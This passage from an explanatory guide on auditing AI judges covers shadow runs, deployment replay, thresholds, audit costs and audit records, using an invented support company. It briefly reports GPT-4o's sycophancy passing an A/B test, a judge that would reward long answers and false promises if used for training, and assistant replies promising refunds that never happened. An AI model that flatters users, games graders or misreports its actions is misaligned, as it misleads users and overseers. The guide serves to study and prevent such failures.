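A rollout stage is useful only if its results can stop the next one. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o was a small stage before a full release, and the model passed because flattering answers scored well on the test's metrics. The invented company would therefore decide in advance which results would stop its rollout. It could give version B to a random 5% of customers, have staff label a random sample of conversations from both versions without knowing which version produced each one, and check every promised refund against the payment records. Volunteers would be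 easier to recruit, but they may be more patient than other customers.

Even a well-designed stage can easily miss rare faults, since 5% of the company's traffic is only 350 conversations a week.

### Shadow running

A team can run a new evaluator on real traffic without letting it decide anything, which is called *shadow running*. Suppose the invented company wants its judge to choose which conversations the support staff follow up. During the shadow run, staff continue to follow up a random sample. The judge marks the same conversations, but nobody sees its marks until the run ends. The team then compares the marks with what staff found.

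This comparison becomes much harder once the judge takes over, because staff then see only the conversations it fails. At the error rates measured earlier, the judge would pass 785 of 1,000 conversations, including 120 that left a problem unsolved, and staff would never see those 120. The company should therefore keep sending staff a random share of the passes after the shadow run ends. A 5% share of the passes would be about 39 conversations per 1,000, including about six false passes.

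A shadow run does not test the judge under optimisation pressure. The judge's marks have no effect on the assistant, so nobody has yet revised or trained the assistant to earn higher marks.

Developers can also test a new assistant by having it answer real customer questions without showing customers the answers. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduces a version of this that uses past conversations. The company takes conversations from a recent deployment, removes identifying details, cuts each one off at a certain point and has the new model write the next reply. It then searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimates how often known kinds will occur. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with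 GPT-5 models.

OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.6 Sol before release, with past conversations from GPT-5.5. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and disallowed replies about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. To test the method, OpenAI also replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 and compared the results with its behaviour in deployment. The estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. This shows that the replay resembles real traffic, but an automated grader labelled the replies. If the grader makes the same mistakes on simulated and real replies, the comparison won't reveal them, so the team still needs people to check a sample.

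Replay also can't show how users would respond to the new model, because everything the user wrote in an old conversation was a reaction to the old model, and the simulation ends with the new model's first reply. Replay could have caught HH's flattery in single answers if somebody had looked for it, but it couldn't have shown whether people would come to depend on the chatbot over weeks of daily use.

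## Deciding how much to audit and whether to deploy

After an audit, an organisation can deploy the evaluator, deploy it for limited uses, repair and retest it, or reject it. The decision depends on the use as well as the evaluator. For example, the invented support company reaches all four decisions about the same judge for different uses.

| Proposed use of the invented judge | Decision | Reason |
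|---|---|---|
| Finding unsolved conversations for staff to review | Deploy | Of the 86 answers it failed, 72 were bad, and staff check each one |
| Deciding which conversations need no follow-up | Limited: short answers only | It catches 83% of short bad answers but 37% of long ones |
| Ranking versions | Limited: versions with answers of similar length, plus some fresh labels | It ranked B above A, largely because it misses bad answers when they are long |
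| Deciding whether a version solves enough problems for release | Repair and retest | It overrates A by 8.5 points and B by about 15 |
| Training the next version | Reject | Training would reward long answers and false promises |

Repairing the judge looks worthwhile because many of its mistakes come from missing records. Looking up payments, current prices and customers' purchases could catch up to 38 of the 48 false passes and raise the true-fail rate from 60% to 92%. This best case assumes that the lookups miss nothing and cause no new false fails, so the team has to retest the judge on fresh labels.

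Some judges can't be repaired with reasonable effort. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* describes failed attempts to match a judge to an expert, for instance when a chatbot promised to do anything a user wanted. A team in this position may have to rely more on human labels and evaluate far fewer answers.

### Why one threshold doesn't suit every decision

Practitioners often want both the true-pass rate and the true-fail rate to be above 90%. skills.sh's *Validate Evaluator* (2026) tells developers to revise a judge until it reaches this level on development labels, then test it once on held-out labels. The testing tool described in AI Eval's *Trusting your judges* uses a fixed 90% threshold on every site. Another guide, *Validation*, accepts 70%. The testing tool follows the advice of Husain and Shankar, who in hamel.dev's *AI Evals* call their recommendations opinions that work in most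 cases, "not universal truths".

The invented judge has rates of 95% and 60%, so it fails both rules, but it is useful for finding conversations to review. A judge can meet the 90% rule and still pick the wrong version. Suppose version A solves 70% of problems and version B solves 68.6%, and another judge passes 95% of good answers from both but rejects 99% of A's bad answers and only 90% of B's. It would pass 66.8% of A's answers and 68.3% of B's, so it would pick B.

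Conversely, a judge that accepts 70% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones could reliably rank two versions that solve 70% and 80% of problems, provided its error rates were the same on both. It would mark 58% and 62% of their answers as correct, and with 10,000 answers from each version, chance would be very unlikely to reverse the order.

How often the system gives bad answers matters too. If 2% of answers are bad, a judge that correctly classifies 90% of bad answers and 90% of good ones will fail 18 bad answers and 98 good ones in every 1,000. This might be acceptable if staff review those 116 answers, because they would find 18 of the 20 bad answers without reading the other 884. It would probably be unacceptable if the system automatically blocked every answer the judge failed.

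Small samples make it hard to know whether a judge meets the rule. *Validate Evaluator* recommends about 50 passes and 50 fails for each type of failure, with 40–45% of the labels reserved for the final test. That leaves about 22 fails in the test set. A judge that catches 20 of them scores 91%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 72% to 97%.

The company can instead derive a threshold from the decision. Suppose it wants to skip follow-up on the answers the judge passes, and will tolerate 100 unnoticed failures per 1,000 conversations. If 30% of answers are bad, the judge has to catch at least two thirds of them. The interval for short answers (72–91%) is entirely above this level, and the interval for long answers (26–49%) entirely below it. The company can therefore use the judge on short answers even if it doesn't reach 90%, as long as no more than 30% of short answers are bad.

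### When an audit is worth its cost

An audit saves money when it prevents a bad decision. Its expected net value is

**chance of a wrong choice × cost of a wrong launch × share of wrong choices the audit prevents − cost of the audit**

Suppose there is a 15% chance that the invented judge picks the wrong version, a wrong launch costs $60,000, and an audit prevents 70% of such errors. The audit saves 0.15 × $60,000 × 0.70 = $6,300 on average. It costs $5,000 ($3,000 for 600 labels and $2,000 for the delay), so the company gains $1,300 on average. If a wrong launch costs only $5,000, the audit saves $525 on average and isn't worth its price. The audit breaks even when a wrong launch costs about $47,600.

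The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Invented case | Expected saving | Cost of audit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $6,300 | $5,000 | +$1,300 |
| Wrong launch costs $5,000 | $525 | $5,000 | −$4,475 |
| Chance of a wrong choice is 10% | $4,200 | $5,000 | −$800 |
| Managers ignore half of the warnings | $3,150 | $5,000 | −$1,850 |
| 300 labels and half the delay, preventing 55% of errors | $4,950 | $2,500 | +$2,450 |

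The smaller audit is the best choice here because the second 300 labels and the extra delay cost $2,500 but save only another $1,350. A team that considered only whether to run the full audit would have missed the better option.

The 15% chance of a wrong choice is also the hardest number to estimate. A company that has kept records can count how often later evidence showed its judge's choices to be wrong. A company without records can only try a range of values and see whether the decision changes. With the original costs, the audit pays for itself if the chance of a wrong choice is above about 12%, but few teams could confidently distinguish 10% from 15%.

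The calculation leaves out false alarms. If the audit wrongly stopped 5% of the good launches, and each one stopped lost the company $20,000, the average loss would be about $850 and the gain from auditing would shrink to $450. On the other hand, the company can reuse the rubric, the failure log and some of the labels in later audits. Average costs are a poor guide when a failure could cause serious injury, because a team may reasonably pay more than the expected loss to prevent that failure.

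Landesberg and Narayan suggest a simpler rule for when to run their transport test. A team can defer it for low-stakes exploration, but should run it before deciding whether to deploy, comparing results over time or comparing versions with similar scores. They estimate that such checks initially add 10–20% to the cost of evaluation, but their labels came from GPT-5, so a team that pays people for labels should expect a larger increase.

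### Dividing money between scores and labels

Once the company has a budget, it has to decide how many answers the judge should score and how many of them staff should label. Landesberg and Narayan treat the uncertainty in the corrected average as the sum of two parts. One shrinks as the judge scores more answers, and the other shrinks as staff label more of them:

**total variance = a/n + b/m**

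Here n is the number of judge scores, m is the number of labels, and a and b measure how much uncertainty a single score or label leaves. If a score costs c and a label costs C, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest when

**m/n = √(c/C) × √(b/a)**

At this ratio, another dollar reduces the variance equally whether the team spends it on scores or on labels. The labels' share of the variance should therefore equal their share of the budget. If their share of the variance is larger, the team should buy more labels.

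In Landesberg and Narayan's example, the judge scored 1,000 answers and GPT-5 labelled 50 of them, at about 16 times the price per answer. Calibrating on those labels caused about 90% of the variance but used 44% of the money. With b/a = 0.45 and a score priced at 0.064 times a label, the best ratio is √0.064 × √0.45, or about 17 labels per 100 scores instead of five. For the same money, they could have bought about 490 scores and 83 labels and reduced the standard error by 14%. They kept labelling at 5% to save money because that was enough to rank the systems well.

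The invented company pays $5 for a label and, say, one cent for a judge score. For its prediction-powered estimate, b is about 0.148 and a is about 0.169, so the best ratio is about one label for every 24 scores. Its 400 labels and 10,000 scores are already close to this. Labels account for 95% of the spending and 96% of the variance. To make the estimate more precise, the company should keep roughly the same ratio, which means spending almost all the extra money on labels.

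A team that doesn't know a and b has to estimate them from a first batch. Landesberg and Narayan suggest about 2,000 answers, with a quarter labelled. If several versions share one calibration, the best number of labels per prompt grows with the square root of the number of versions, so it is twice as high for four versions as for one.

The rule only minimises the uncertainty of an average, so it doesn't set aside labels for finding rare failures, comparing slices or running the transport test on a new version. With 600 labels, the invented company might use 400 on random answers from both versions and 100 on cases where it expects trouble, and keep 100 for a retest after repairs.

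### The audit record

The failure log covers individual cases, but the company also needs a summary of what it has tested and what the judge is fit for. Otherwise, someone may find the judge a year later and use it to train a model. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) gives three useful questions for the first entry: what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The invented company's record looks like this:

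| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The judge can show whether support staff would find more of a new version's conversations solved; no claim about repeat contacts or renewals |
| Goal labels | 400 random answers from A and 200 from B, labelled by support staff under rubric edition 3 |
| Error rates | On A: true-pass rate 95%, true-fail rate 60% (short answers 83%, long answers 37%). On B: true-fail rate about 40% |
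| Known divergence cases | 48 false passes and 14 false fails on A; the most common are promises of actions that never took place |
| Range tested | Versions A and B; choosing among up to 64 drafts from the current assistant; no training |
| Permitted uses | Finding conversations for review; skipping follow-up on short answers; ranking versions with answers of similar length |
| Owner | Lead engineer for the judge; the head of support can stop a launch |
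| New audit | After any of the events below, and every six months |

A completed record can give false reassurance. A compliance practitioner writing in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that organisations can become good at proving they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The permitted uses partly guard against this, because a team can compare its planned use with them.

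The amount of work in a new audit depends on what changed.

| Event | What the company can reuse | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New judge model or prompt | The labelled test answers, if nobody has used them to revise the judge | The new judge's marks on them |
| New assistant model or instructions | The rubric and the failure log | Labels on the new version's answers |
| New users, language or product | The rubric, if it still fits | Labels on the new conversations |
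| Changed rubric | The conversations | New labels wherever the change matters |
| More drafts, or training on the score | The ordinary error rates as a starting point | Labels on answers produced under the new pressure |

Some changes are gradual or unannounced. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* recommends human review at regular intervals as well as after material changes, with some random sampling each time. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest having the judge periodically rescore a fixed set of answers. If the ranking of those answers changes, the judge has changed. This check needs no new labels, but it can't detect a change in the assistant's answers or in what customers ask.

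### Remedies for the organisational obstacles

Teams sometimes measure a system and then do nothing with the result. They can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on an action for each possible result. The invented company could decide to launch B only if its interval lies above A's, keep A if the intervals overlap, and stop work on B if its interval lies below. B's interval of 62–75% overlaps A's 65.5–74.5%, so the company keeps A. Landesberg and Narayan's procedure includes similar rules, such as that if more than 5% of a new system's scores fall outside the range covered by labels, the team should report rankings but no levels.

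The evidence for agreeing in advance is indirect. METR's widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company with no plan for a low groundedness score, illustrate the problem but don't show that advance agreement solves it. Managers can also break an agreement when a launch date is close.

If nobody is responsible for an audit, the company can give one person the power to block a launch, preferably someone whose own targets don't depend on it. After overriding testers' concerns about GPT-4o, OpenAI promised to let such concerns block a launch, but one failure isn't enough to tell whether a named person would have decided differently. A veto can also cause needless delays, so the person who holds it needs the agreed rules as much as the launch team does.

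Reserving money and staff time for labels at the start of a project helps teams pay for audits and finish them on time. Collecting labels can take months, as it did for two teams in the study by Pan and colleagues. But starting early is not enough, because most of the coding-agent developers Lyu and colleagues interviewed still lacked a trustworthy signal of quality.

None of these interview studies and surveys compared teams that used one of the three remedies with similar teams that didn't. The remedies take little enough effort that the reasoning for them justifies trying them, though a team should record whether its decisions change.

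### Official guidance

The idea of an internal audit before launch is older than AI judges. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a process with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. They drew on practices from aerospace, medicine and finance, where companies document risks before a product reaches the public. Their audit examines an AI system and its possible effects on people rather than the accuracy of an evaluator. It is a forerunner of the audit record because each stage produces documents that reviewers can use to decide whether a project should continue. They illustrated the process with an invented company, so the paper is not evidence that the process improves decisions.

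In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmarks. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every evaluation objective.

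A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, was open for comment until 6 October 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building assessments around an organisation's own objectives instead of using one-size-fits-all tests. This approach is consistent with the argument against a universal threshold.

The most direct official advice on checking a judge comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from ten jurisdictions, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on NIST's first draft, recommends that outside evaluators validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends that they make the decision to automate grading an explicit step, because automation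 can push them towards measuring qualities that are easy for a machine to score.

The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it sets no threshold for how closely a judge has to agree with people. It also excludes agents and evaluations that organisations build for themselves, so it doesn't apply to most of what the invented company does. The network points to a stricter standard in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.
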